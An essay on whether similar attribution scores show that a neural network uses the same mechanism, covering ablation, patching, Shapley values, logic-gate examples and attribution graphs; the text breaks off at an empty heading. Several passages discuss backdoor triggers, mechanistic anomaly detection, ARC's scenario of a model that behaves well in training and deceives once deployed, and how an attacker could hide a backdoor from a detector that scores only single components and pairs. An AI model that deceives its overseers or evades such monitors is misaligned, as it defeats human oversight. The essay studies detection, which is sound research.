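# Whether matching attribution profiles imply the same mechanism in a neural network

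## Attribution profiles, mechanisms and the inference from one to the other

Attribution methods divide the credit for a neural network's output among the features of the input, the training examples, or the network's own internal parts. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that all three kinds rest on much the same techniques. Scores for internal parts belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Similar internal scores for two outputs are not enough to show that the network computed both in the same way, though researchers may be tempted to conclude that it did.

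An image classifier may label a photograph "airplane" because parts of the network respond to wings and a fuselage. It may also do so because an attacker added pictures bearing a small checkerboard to the training data, all labelled "airplane", so that the network now gives that label to anything with the pattern on it. Such a planted response is called a backdoor, and the checkerboard is its trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) opens with these two cases. If a photograph of a real airplane carried the checkerboard, the label would be correct, so checking it against the truth would not reveal the backdoor. This is a small instance of what Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people know about how they do it.

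### Scoring the parts

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can score or alter separately. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) describes the network as a graph of computations in which each component is a function from its incoming connections to an outgoing one. The paper does not fix the size of a component. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the components might be whole attention blocks, single attention heads (units that carry information between positions in a text) or individual parameters.

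An attribution score measures how much one component contributed to an output, according to a given method. The attribution profile of an output is the list of these scores, one for each component. Two profiles match when they are close by a chosen measure, for example when they are strongly correlated.

There are several ways to get the numbers. Write *f*(*x*) for the quantity of interest on input *x*, say the classifier's raw score for "airplane". The plainest method is ablation, which removes a component or replaces its activity with a neutral value:

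$$A_k(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with component } k \text{ ablated})$$

If the airplane score is 7 with the network intact and 4 with component *k* ablated, the component's attribution score is 3. This score can change with the neutral value used for the ablation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that zero, the component's average activity and a random value are all in common use. Shah and colleagues add that ablation does not simply remove the component. The rest of the network still runs, but on values it may never receive in ordinary use, and the score includes its response to them.

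Activation patching avoids an arbitrary neutral value by borrowing a real one from another input. It takes three runs. The first is a clean run on *x*, and the second is a run on a corrupted input *x′*, perhaps the same photograph with the wings blurred. The third repeats the corrupted run but restores one component to the activity *a*ₖ(*x*) that it had in the clean run. The score is the amount of the original output that comes back:

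$$P_k(x, x') = f(x' \text{ with } a_k \text{ set to } a_k(x)) - f(x')$$

Patching needs a fresh run for every component, which is expensive in a large network. Attribution patching replaces those runs with a straight-line estimate. It multiplies the change in the component's activity by the gradient, that is, by how steeply the output responds to a tiny change in that activity during the corrupted run:

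$$G_k(x, x') = \big(a_k(x) - a_k(x')\big) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}(x')$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all components at once. The estimate is good where the output responds roughly linearly to the component and poor where the response curves or flattens out.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the components are the players. Let *N* be the set of all *n* components, and let *v*(*S*) be the output when only the components in *S* are active. Then

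$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what component *k* adds to a group that is already in place. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly that group comes before *k*. The Shapley value is therefore a component's average marginal contribution over all orders of adding the components. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026), which applies it to the parts of a credit-loss forecast, lists its desirable properties. These include efficiency, which means that the scores add up to the whole amount to be shared out, and a score of zero for any component that never changes anything. For a given *v*, the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies axioms of this kind. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial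 Optimization* (2026) stresses how much the scores depend on the choice of *v*. For components, that choice includes what to put in place of the absent ones, so the problem with neutral values applies here too.

Another method fits all the scores together. Shah and colleagues ablate many random groups of components, record the outputs, and use regression to find the scores whose sums best predict those outputs. They acknowledge that a network full of nonlinear interactions isn't additive, but defend the sum as a useful approximation. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) criticizes additive scores for leaving out effects that components produce only jointly.

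A profile describes a network under one method and one choice of replacement values, so comparing two profiles makes sense only if both come from the same procedure. Even then, two different computations can get the same score under one method and different scores under another. Suppose a component has activity 2, and the next component either doubles its input or squares it. The output is 4 in both cases, although an activity of 3 would have given 6 and 9. Setting the first component to zero reduces the output from 4 to 0 in both cases, so its ablation score is 4 either way. Attribution patching from a corrupted value of 0 instead multiplies the change in activity, 2, by the gradient at 0, which is 2 for doubling and 0 for squaring, so the scores are 4 and 0.

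### Which parts, which connections, which functions

The doubling and squaring networks share the parts that mattered and the way those parts were connected, but one part computed a different function in each network. A profile gives direct evidence only about which parts mattered and how they were connected.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, similarly distinguish the "where" of an explanation from the "what". The "where" is a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out the task and includes at least one path from input to output. The "what" is the algorithm that the circuit runs. They imagine a network that recognises rectangles. Some modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last one checks that four right angles are present. Scores could show that all these modules matter, and a map of the connections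 could show that the angle detectors feed the last module. Neither would show whether that module requires all four angles or also accepts three, which determines whether the network recognises a rectangle with one corner hidden.

A mechanism here is how the components compute the output, including the function each one applies to its inputs and how the results combine. This is close to the usage in the theory of causation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the mechanism of a variable as the function that sets its value from the values of the other variables.

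Under that definition, two outputs of one network, such as those for the two airplanes, can come from different mechanisms even though the network's weights are fixed and each neuron applies the same function to every input. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all of its parts on every input, or at least not equally. Many neurons, for example, output exactly zero when their input falls below a threshold, and then they have no effect on anything downstream. The network can therefore use different parts for the wings and the checkerboard, or use the same parts differently.

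### When two mechanisms count as one

Whether two computations are "the same" depends on how finely one describes them. Sun and Toneva (2026) describe the two extremes in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. The coarsest description treats a whole network as a single function from inputs to outputs, so any two networks with the same outputs have the same mechanism. The finest treats every neuron as a separate variable and tracks each multiplication, so almost any change to the weights makes a new mechanism, even a change nobody would care about. Useful comparisons lie between these extremes, at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the algorithmic level.

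One of their examples shows that "in between" is still a wide range. The task is to decide whether a list of *n* numbers contains each of 1 to *n* exactly once. A network could sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, 3 and so on, or it could look for duplicates, since a list of the right length with no repeats must be complete. These are clearly different methods. Sorting upwards and sorting downwards, however, are different methods if the description mentions the direction, but the same method if it says only "sort, then compare". Which description to use depends on the purpose of the comparison, not on anything inside the network.

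Under one of several criteria for sameness, two computations are the same if corresponding interventions always have corresponding effects. An intervention forces some components to chosen values and lets the rest of the network run on. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers use this idea to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. They change a step in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check whether the outputs still agree. The criterion requires far more information than a profile contains. With 20 components, an ablation profile records 20 interventions, but there are over a million different groups of components to ablate, even if ablated components are only ever set to their neutral values. Even this test may not single out one algorithm. Researchers have to choose which patterns of activity stand for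 which step, and Méloux and colleagues found that several incompatible algorithms can pass perfectly.

Sun and Toneva prefer to require the same abstract algorithm, and they define sameness in a way that doesn't require writing the algorithm down. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This compares families of circuits rather than single circuits, which helps because many circuits can implement one algorithm and one circuit can have several interpretations. The definition still depends on a level of description. Sun and Toneva accept this and argue that a definition that didn't depend on one would have pathological consequences.

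Another proposal, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, is that two outputs arise in the same way if one explanation of the model's behaviour covers both.

### How the inference can fail, and who relies on it

The inference from matching profiles to a shared mechanism can fail in two ways. Two different mechanisms can produce the same profile, as doubling and squaring did under ablation. A mechanism can also change, across inputs or during further training, while its profile stays the same, because the same components matter just as much but do different things. The converse also occurs, when one mechanism produces different profiles. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares this to degeneracy in biology, in which structurally different elements perform the same function.

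Researchers already use this inference. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), for example, scores a model's components while the model makes a decision and again while it reports on how it decides, and uses the similarity between the two sets of scores to tell faithful reports from unfaithful ones. Similar scores may well be evidence of faithfulness, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often unfaithful reports could produce the same similarity.

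This inference matters most in mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC proposed in 2022 as a way to flag outputs that a model produced in an unusual way, even when the input and output look normal. The detector starts from a trusted set of examples on which people assume that the model works as it should. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* frames the task as determining how much of the difference between the model's output on a new input and its average output comes from the reasons that explain the variation on the trusted examples, and how much comes from something new. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, present the method as an aid to supervision when a model is sensitive to factors that its supervisors do not know about. Backdoors are a convenient test because the experimenter knows which outputs came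 from the trigger. The hope is that detectors which catch backdoors will also catch unusual processing that nobody planted. The detector only has to flag anomalies, which people can then diagnose with interpretability tools.

A simple detector of this kind would store the profiles of the trusted examples and flag any new output whose profile is far from all of them. Whenever it does not flag an output, it relies on the inference that a matching profile presumably means the normal mechanism. If one mechanism can have several profiles, the detector raises false alarms, which take time to investigate. It also misses outputs produced by an abnormal mechanism when that mechanism can share a profile with the normal one.

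ARC's own worry about deception has this second form. It imagines a model that predicts accurately during training because it has worked out that it must do so to survive, then deliberately gives wrong answers once in use. ARC expects both behaviours to "involve the same parts of the model" but hopes that a detector can still separate them by mechanism. A list of which parts mattered would be of little help there. Other detectors do not score components, such as those built on influence functions, which measure how far the model's behaviour on two examples depends on the same parameters. These detectors still need some measurable similarity between two computations as a proxy for sameness of mechanism.

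## Logic gates and a microprocessor: what scores for single parts leave out

Several mechanisms can share one profile even when there are only two components. Suppose that component A of an image classifier responds to wings and component B to a fuselage, and that a later unit combines the two into an "airplane" signal. Both components are on for a given photograph and off at the baseline, the neutral state used for comparison. The later unit might be an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both components are on, or an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one is on, or it might average the two. All three units output 1 for the photograph and 0 at the baseline.

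With *v*(A) for the output when only A is on and *v*(∅) for the output when neither is, the Shapley value of A averages over just two orders of joining:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\,[v(A)-v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12\,[v(AB)-v(B)]$$

In the AND gate, A adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second. In the OR gate, it adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, and in the averager it adds 1/2 either way. A's contribution averages 1/2 in each unit, and so does B's, by symmetry. All three units therefore have the profile (1/2, 1/2), but if a hangar hid the wings, the AND gate would output 0, the OR gate 1 and the averager 1/2.

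Simpler scores separate these three. Removing one component while the other stays on, as ablation does, lowers the output by 1 in the AND gate, 0 in the OR gate and 1/2 in the averager. Adding one component to the baseline raises it by 0, 1 and 1/2. But removal doesn't separate the AND gate from the XNOR gate, which outputs 1 whenever its two inputs are equal, including when both are off. Switching off either component takes the output of both gates from 1 to 0, so both score (1, 1). They differ when both components are off, as with a photograph of empty sky, which the XNOR gate would label an airplane and the AND gate would not.

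| Unit | *v*(∅) | *v*(A) | *v*(B) | *v*(AB) | Shapley value of each | Removing one | Adding one | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Averager | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| XNOR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +2 |

The last column is the interaction term, *v*(AB) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) + *v*(∅), which is the joint effect of the two components minus the sum of their separate effects. It has a different value for each of the four units. It also equals the removal effect minus the addition effect, so those two experiments together identify the gate.

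One network could use different gates for different outputs. For example, a unit that fires on either of two signals in one photograph may need both in another if activity elsewhere in the network raises its threshold.

### Counting what the scores drop

The amount of information the profile loses grows quickly with the number of components, *n*. If every output is measured relative to the baseline, so that *v*(∅) is 0, then *v* has one free value for each non-empty group of components. That makes 2ⁿ − 1 values, which *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players* (2026) gives as the dimension of the space of such games. The profile holds only *n* numbers, so *v* can change in 2ⁿ − 1 − *n* independent ways without changing any Shapley value. That is 1 way for two components, 11 for four and 1,013 for ten.

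A decomposition in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) shows where the information goes. Every *v* is a weighted sum of AND gates, one for each non-empty group, and only one set of weights works. The Shapley value splits the weight of each gate equally among its members. If *d*(*S*) is the weight of the gate on group *S*, then

$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \ni k} \frac{d(S)}{|S|}$$

For two components, the weight on the pair is the interaction term, and A's score is its own weight plus half the pair's. An OR gate equals A plus B minus their AND gate, so A scores 1 − 1/2. A scores 0 + 1/2 in an AND gate and 1/2 + 0 in the averager. All three totals are 1/2, so the score doesn't show how much comes from A alone and how much from its share of the joint effect.

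Relative to its baseline, the XNOR gate equals an AND gate minus an OR gate, so its Shapley values are (0, 0), the same as for a unit with no connection to either component. *Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value* states that, in general, two games have the same Shapley values exactly when their difference is a game in which every player's Shapley value is zero. For two components, every such difference is a multiple of the XNOR gate, measured relative to its baseline. Game theorists call finding all games with given Shapley values the "inverse problem". *Games with Identical Shapley Values*, by Béal, Manea and colleagues, surveys several families of zero-value games that can be used to build the full set of solutions.

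With two components, removal and addition scores together determine how every combination changes the output. With three, they do so if the intact and baseline outputs are also known, because addition gives the value of each single component and removal gives the value of each group with one missing. With four, neither experiment measures the groups of two. For example, one network might compute "(A and B) or (C and D)" and another "(A and C) or (B and D)". No component activates either network alone, so every addition score is 0 in both. Any three components contain a working pair, so every removal score is also 0, and by symmetry every Shapley value is 1/4. Suppose A and B detect an airplane's wings and fuselage, and C and D detect the two halves of a checkerboard trigger. The first network recognises an ordinary airplane, but the second does not, because it needs the wings with one half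 of the checkerboard or the fuselage with the other half.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large family of attribution methods, collisions of this kind exist for any local distinction a user wants to draw.

Their theorem is about scores for input features and covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output on the input *x* and the average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP, a widely used tool built on Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

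The proof can be illustrated with a one-feature model, where completeness forces the score to equal the output at *x* minus the baseline output, whatever the function does around *x*. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the function *f*(*u*) = *u* scores 1, and so does a function that rises as 3*u* until *u* = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − *u*. Increasing the feature slightly from 1 raises the first function's output and lowers the second's. In general, for any behaviour near *x* and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both by adjusting the function away from *x* to produce that score.

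Therefore, no test that uses only the score can reliably tell two local behaviours apart. The test's worst-case rates of correct "yes" answers and correct "no" answers add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin flip. This result holds under mild conditions. The feature must be able to vary around *x*, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to follow the chosen behaviour near *x* and be piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

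A worst case over all possible models is little evidence of how often attribution scores mislead in trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the score and the slope differed in sign in a quarter to a half of cases. They then trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Plain gradients, which are not complete and depend only on the model near *x*, sometimes did better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

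The argument should also apply to internal components if one treats a layer's activity as the features and the rest of the network as the model. If raising a component's activity raises one network's output and lowers another's, the two networks apply different functions to it, so a score that fits both cannot establish a shared mechanism. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it, for example by varying the feature and observing the output. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) later gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

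### AND, OR and ADDER gates in language models

Nobody knows in advance which gates a language model contains, but researchers can run both the removal and the addition experiment on it. Denoising, the form of activation patching described in the previous section, corresponds to addition. Noising does the reverse by putting corrupted activity into a clean run, so it corresponds to removal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that noising tests whether an activation is necessary for a behaviour and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Noising one input of an OR gate changes nothing because the other input is still clean, and denoising one input of an AND gate restores nothing because the other is still corrupted.

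Backup heads are attention heads that take over a task when an experimenter disrupts the head that normally does it. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of them as OR gates. The compensation is usually partial. In one case they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so ablation showed only about 30% of the original head's contribution.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used the contrast to sort the connections in a circuit. Connections found only by noising belong to an AND gate, those found only by denoising belong to an OR gate, and those found by both belong to an ADDER, which sums its inputs. They first built a one-layer transformer with two attention heads and a known gate, and applied three standard circuit-finding methods to it in their usual noising form. All three found both heads in the AND gate and the ADDER.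 In the OR gate, a gradient-based estimate found neither head, while a greedy search and a learned mask each found only one, and which one they found depended on the search order or the starting values.

The team then studied GPT-2 small, an early language model that interpretability researchers often use. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. To check the sorting, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the output changed. For AND gates, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one changed it very little. For ADDERs, removing two changed it much more than removing one, as expected if the inputs contribute independently.

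The gates also matched what earlier work had found about the heads in this circuit. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head, which continues repeated patterns, needed input both from heads that detect duplicated words and from heads that look at the previous word. OR gates joined heads with the same function, which suggests spare copies. A list of removal scores would not show this difference in mechanism, nor would an attribution graph whose edges record only the strength of each influence.

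The procedure compares two circuits, and it mistakes ADDERs for AND or OR gates if one circuit has many more connections than the other, so Chen and colleagues gave both the same number. Circuits that combined noising and denoising were more complete, in that removing them hurt performance on the task more, but they reproduced the model's output no better than the usual kind. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their contribution as largely theoretical. Their scheme also has no category for an XNOR gate. Both interventions change its output, and the methods measure only the size of the change, so its connections would be classified as an ADDER's. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) has since used the three types to study how further training changes a language model's circuits.

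### Three games on one chip

In a trained network, researchers rarely know the true mechanism, so they cannot easily check what a profile missed. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. This processor ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Hobbyists had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 of its main transistors while it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

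Neuroscientists often study a brain region by looking at what an animal can no longer do once the region is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the same to every transistor in turn. They forced it permanently on, started each game and checked whether the system got as far as drawing the first frame. The damage stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors, two games for 200 and one game for 186. For 1,565 it stopped none. (These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

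The transistors make up simple circuits such as adders, which any program may use, and a game depends on a given transistor only because its code happens to exercise that circuit. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from these results that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor". An engineering student would explain roughly that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then does arithmetic on numbers held in registers. The experiment revealed neither this process nor the adders. A one-bit adder computes its carry with an AND gate and its sum with an XOR gate (the reverse of XNOR), which outputs 1 only when its inputs differ. When both inputs are on, each has a Shapley value of zero for the XOR gate's output.

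Each game's list of essential and inessential transistors can be treated as its profile. Only 386 transistors distinguish the games, and it follows from the same counts that two games agree, on average, on about 93% of the chip, even though they are different programs. Some of this agreement reflects shared machinery, since all three games use the same adders and registers, and a test that ends at the first frame may mostly exercise similar start-up code. The games largely share a mechanism at the level of circuits but not at the level of the program, and the profile does not distinguish between these levels.

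Jonas and Kording thought that damage experiments would be more informative if the chip could repeat a single operation, because each result would then concern one function. Kording later worked on another remedy, removing parts in combination. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar, Kording and colleagues (2025) disabled many groups of units and computed Shapley values from the results. They applied this method to Mixtral, a language model that routes its work among 256 sub-networks called "experts". Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 14 percentage points, about as much as removing one top expert.

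Their method still reduces all those combinations to one number per unit, so it cannot separate an AND gate from an OR gate. Some of the matches it produced are also easy to misread. In the later layers of Mixtral, the profiles for addition, subtraction and multiplication correlated strongly with one another. These are different operations, so the computations must differ somewhere, even if the same experts carry out much of each one. In a digit classifier, 4 and 9 also had similar profiles. Dixit and colleagues carefully define that similarity as the reuse of the same neurons, which a profile can support.

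### Exact effects in a model of the fly's eye

Most methods used on large networks only estimate the effects of removing parts. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested whether exact measurements would solve the problem. It used flyvis, a network that estimates motion from video and whose wiring follows a map of the fruit fly's visual system. Flyvis has 604 adjustable connections, each covering all the contacts from one cell type to another. That is few enough to intervene on every one and measure the effect directly.

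Dhawan did this for ten trained versions of the network and two motion responses. The true effect of removing a connection depended on whether its signal was replaced by zero, by its average on other stimuli, or by its signal from a different stimulus. Dhawan then compared the true effects under average replacement with two versions of attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate, adapted to connections. One version assumed average replacement, and the other assumed replacement by zero.

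Both versions picked out the important connections well, with an AUROC of 0.970 for the matching version and 0.933 for the mismatched one. AUROC here is the chance that the estimate ranks a randomly chosen member of the true top 20 above a randomly chosen other connection, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Over the whole list, only the matching version ranked the connections well. Its rank correlation was 0.872, compared with 0.126 for the mismatched version, on a scale where identical orderings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The gap remained when Dhawan kept only the hundred or so strongest connections (0.783 against 0.132), so tiny effects in meaningless order don't explain it.

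Two outputs whose profiles correlate strongly when the replacement value is zero may therefore not match when it is an average. A short list of the most important connections is more robust, but even the matching version's top 20 included only about 13 of the true top 20.

Dhawan also tested whether the top-ranked connections were sufficient by setting all the others to zero and checking whether the network still reproduced its original motion estimate on at least six of eight clips. When connections were ranked by the true effect of removing each one alone, a median of 320 of the 604 had to stay. Redundancy may be part of the reason. If two connections are interchangeable, removing either one does little damage, so both rank low, but the reduced network still needs one of them.

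Searches found much smaller sets of connections when the discarded connections kept their average signal on the same clip. They succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections, but only three of those sets contained any route from the light-sensitive cells to the output. The averages carried information about the clip, and the selected connections mostly passed it along.

### Interaction scores and their cost

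Nothing obliges researchers to stop at scores for single parts, and interaction scores recover much of what those scores lose. For two components *i* and *j* and a background group *S* of other components that are on, the interaction is

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

The Shapley interaction index, as *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) defines it, is a weighted average of such terms over all backgrounds. It distinguishes the two four-component networks that had the same single scores. In "(A and B) or (C and D)", the index is 2/3 for A with B and −1/3 for A with C. In the other network the two values are swapped. The index is positive for components in the same pair, which only work together, and negative for components from different pairs, which can partly replace each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the players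 can be neurons as well as input features.

For larger groups, *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) likewise writes the interaction of *k* components as a sum, with alternating signs, over all 2ᵏ ways of switching them on and off. A table of the interactions of every size would determine *v* completely, but it would have as many entries as *v* itself. Flyvis has 182,106 pairs of connections and about 36.5 million triples. Averaging over backgrounds takes even more computation, because an exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the components. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) uses an approximation for this reason.

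There is also no single correct interaction score. The axioms that uniquely determine the Shapley value have natural extensions to groups, but *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that the extended axioms don't determine a unique score. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) proposes a different index from the one in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, and *Faith-Shap* proposes a third. So a profile that includes interactions also depends on which index is chosen.

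Another approach scores whole paths through the network. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a small network that computes *a* + *b* − *ab*, which is an OR gate when the inputs are 0 or 1. The signal *a* reaches the output both directly and through an intermediate unit. For some inputs these two paths cancel, so *a* gets a score of zero even though it is active and both paths carry a signal. Similarly, in a network trained on handwritten digits, one neuron was highly active on images of 3 but contributed little to the answer "3", because strong positive and negative paths from it cancelled out.

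The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, to about 10²⁸ in a twelve-layer network of modest width. Liu and colleagues use a search that finds the strongest paths without listing the rest. But each path still receives a single number, which in their small example is its Shapley value. This number again averages over how one path changes the effect of another. Fully describing how one path's effect depends on the others would take 2ᵏ⁻¹ separate measurements for *k* paths.

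Most interactions may be small in practice, since Shah and colleagues found that simple sums predict the effects of ablation fairly well. If so, pairs may be enough to explain ordinary behaviour. That assumption is less safe for an anomaly detector, which is meant to catch outputs for which the usual regularities fail. An attacker who knew that the detector scored only single components and pairs could, in principle, build a backdoor out of larger groups.

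Interactions also recover only what we can learn by switching components on and off. The doubling and squaring units from the previous section have one component each, and for *n* = 1 the formula gives 2¹ − 1 − 1 = 0 lost dimensions. Every score built from the on and off values is still the same for both units, because they differ only at other levels of activity.

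## Attribution graphs: what an arrow between two components leaves out

An attribution graph records which components influenced which others on a given input, and how strongly, so it includes the connections that a profile's list of scores leaves out. If the graphs of two outputs match, the same components were active and influenced each other by the same amounts. That is better evidence of a shared mechanism than two matching profiles, but each arrow still reduces one component's influence on another to a single number.

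### Building the graph for one prompt

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, build attribution graphs. In a transformer, each token (a word or part of a word) has a running list of numbers called its residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which sit between the attention layers, are layers of ordinary neurons that process each token separately.

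Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so the first step is to replace them. A transcoder is a second network that reads what an MLP reads and learns to predict the MLP's output. It does so through a very large set of units called features, of which only a few are active at a time, and these are usually easier to interpret than neurons. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

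$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here *x* is the residual stream at layer ℓ, *a* is the activity of the features, and *ŷ* is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU passes a value on if it exceeds a threshold and outputs zero otherwise. Training penalizes prediction errors and active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

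The predictions are imperfect. When a transcoder replaced every MLP in a small 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. In the second step, the researchers therefore correct the replacement for the one prompt under study. They add each prediction error back in as a constant, and they hold the attention patterns and the denominators the model uses to rescale its streams at their values from the original run.

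An attention head computes a score for each token it can look at and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. These weights are its attention pattern. It then copies information from the tokens in proportion to their weights:

$$h_q = \sum_k \alpha_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k, \qquad \alpha_{qk} = \text{softmax}_k\big(x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k\big)$$

The weights *α* depend on the streams, so the head's output is normally a nonlinear function of its inputs. If *α* is held constant, the output is a weighted sum. With the denominators also fixed and the transcoder replacing the MLPs, every path from one feature to the next is linear.

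This makes the third step simple. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is the activity of the source times a weight that adds up all the direct routes between them:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The weights of a feature's incoming edges sum exactly to its total input before the threshold. The last step, pruning, by default removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%.

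The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right places, but "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph holds fixed.

### Two heads behind one arrow

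Suppose two models have to continue "The red car stopped. Its colour was". One relies on an attention head that always attends to the second word. The other relies on a head that attends to whichever word names a colour. On this prompt, both heads put all their attention on "red". If the "red" feature has an activation of 2 in both models, and each head passes it to a "say red" feature with a strength of 1.5, the edge between the two features is 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 in both, where the 1 is the attention weight. The two models therefore have the same graph.

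On "The old red car stopped. Its colour was", the position head copies "old" and the meaning head still copies "red". The graphs for this prompt differ, but a researcher could not have known from the first pair of graphs to try it. The problem can also arise within one model. An edge sums the contributions of all the heads between its two components, so a model could switch from the meaning head to the position head when a trigger appears, and the edge would be 3 with or without the trigger.

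Language models mix mechanisms of this kind. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied texts such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. A model could reach the answer "tea" by any of three mechanisms. It could retrieve the word from the fourth pair (a positional mechanism), retrieve it from the pair that contains Tim (a lexical mechanism), or follow a pointer to "tea" itself that an earlier step had set up (what they call a reflexive mechanism).

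To separate the mechanisms, they ran the model on a second text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked about Ann. They then copied the activity at the last token into the run on the first text. Ann is in the second pair of the second text, so the positional mechanism gives "jam", the second item in the first text. The lexical mechanism gives "ale", which Ann loves in the first text, and the reflexive mechanism gives "pie".

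All nine models tested, from 2 to 72 billion parameters, used a mixture of mechanisms. In lists of twenty groups, position controlled the answer near the beginning and the end but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. Two correct answers from the same list can therefore depend on different mechanisms, even though an attribution graph computed with frozen attention would have an arrow from the correct item to the output in both cases.

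Some attention heads differ only in how they choose which token to copy. An induction head normally finds an earlier copy of the current token and repeats the token that followed it. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found one in the model Haiku that matches sounds instead. At the end of "gleam" in a poem, it attends to the line break after "dream" and promotes another line break. They write that once the head has selected a token, "it copies just like a literal induction head".

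### Explaining where a head attends

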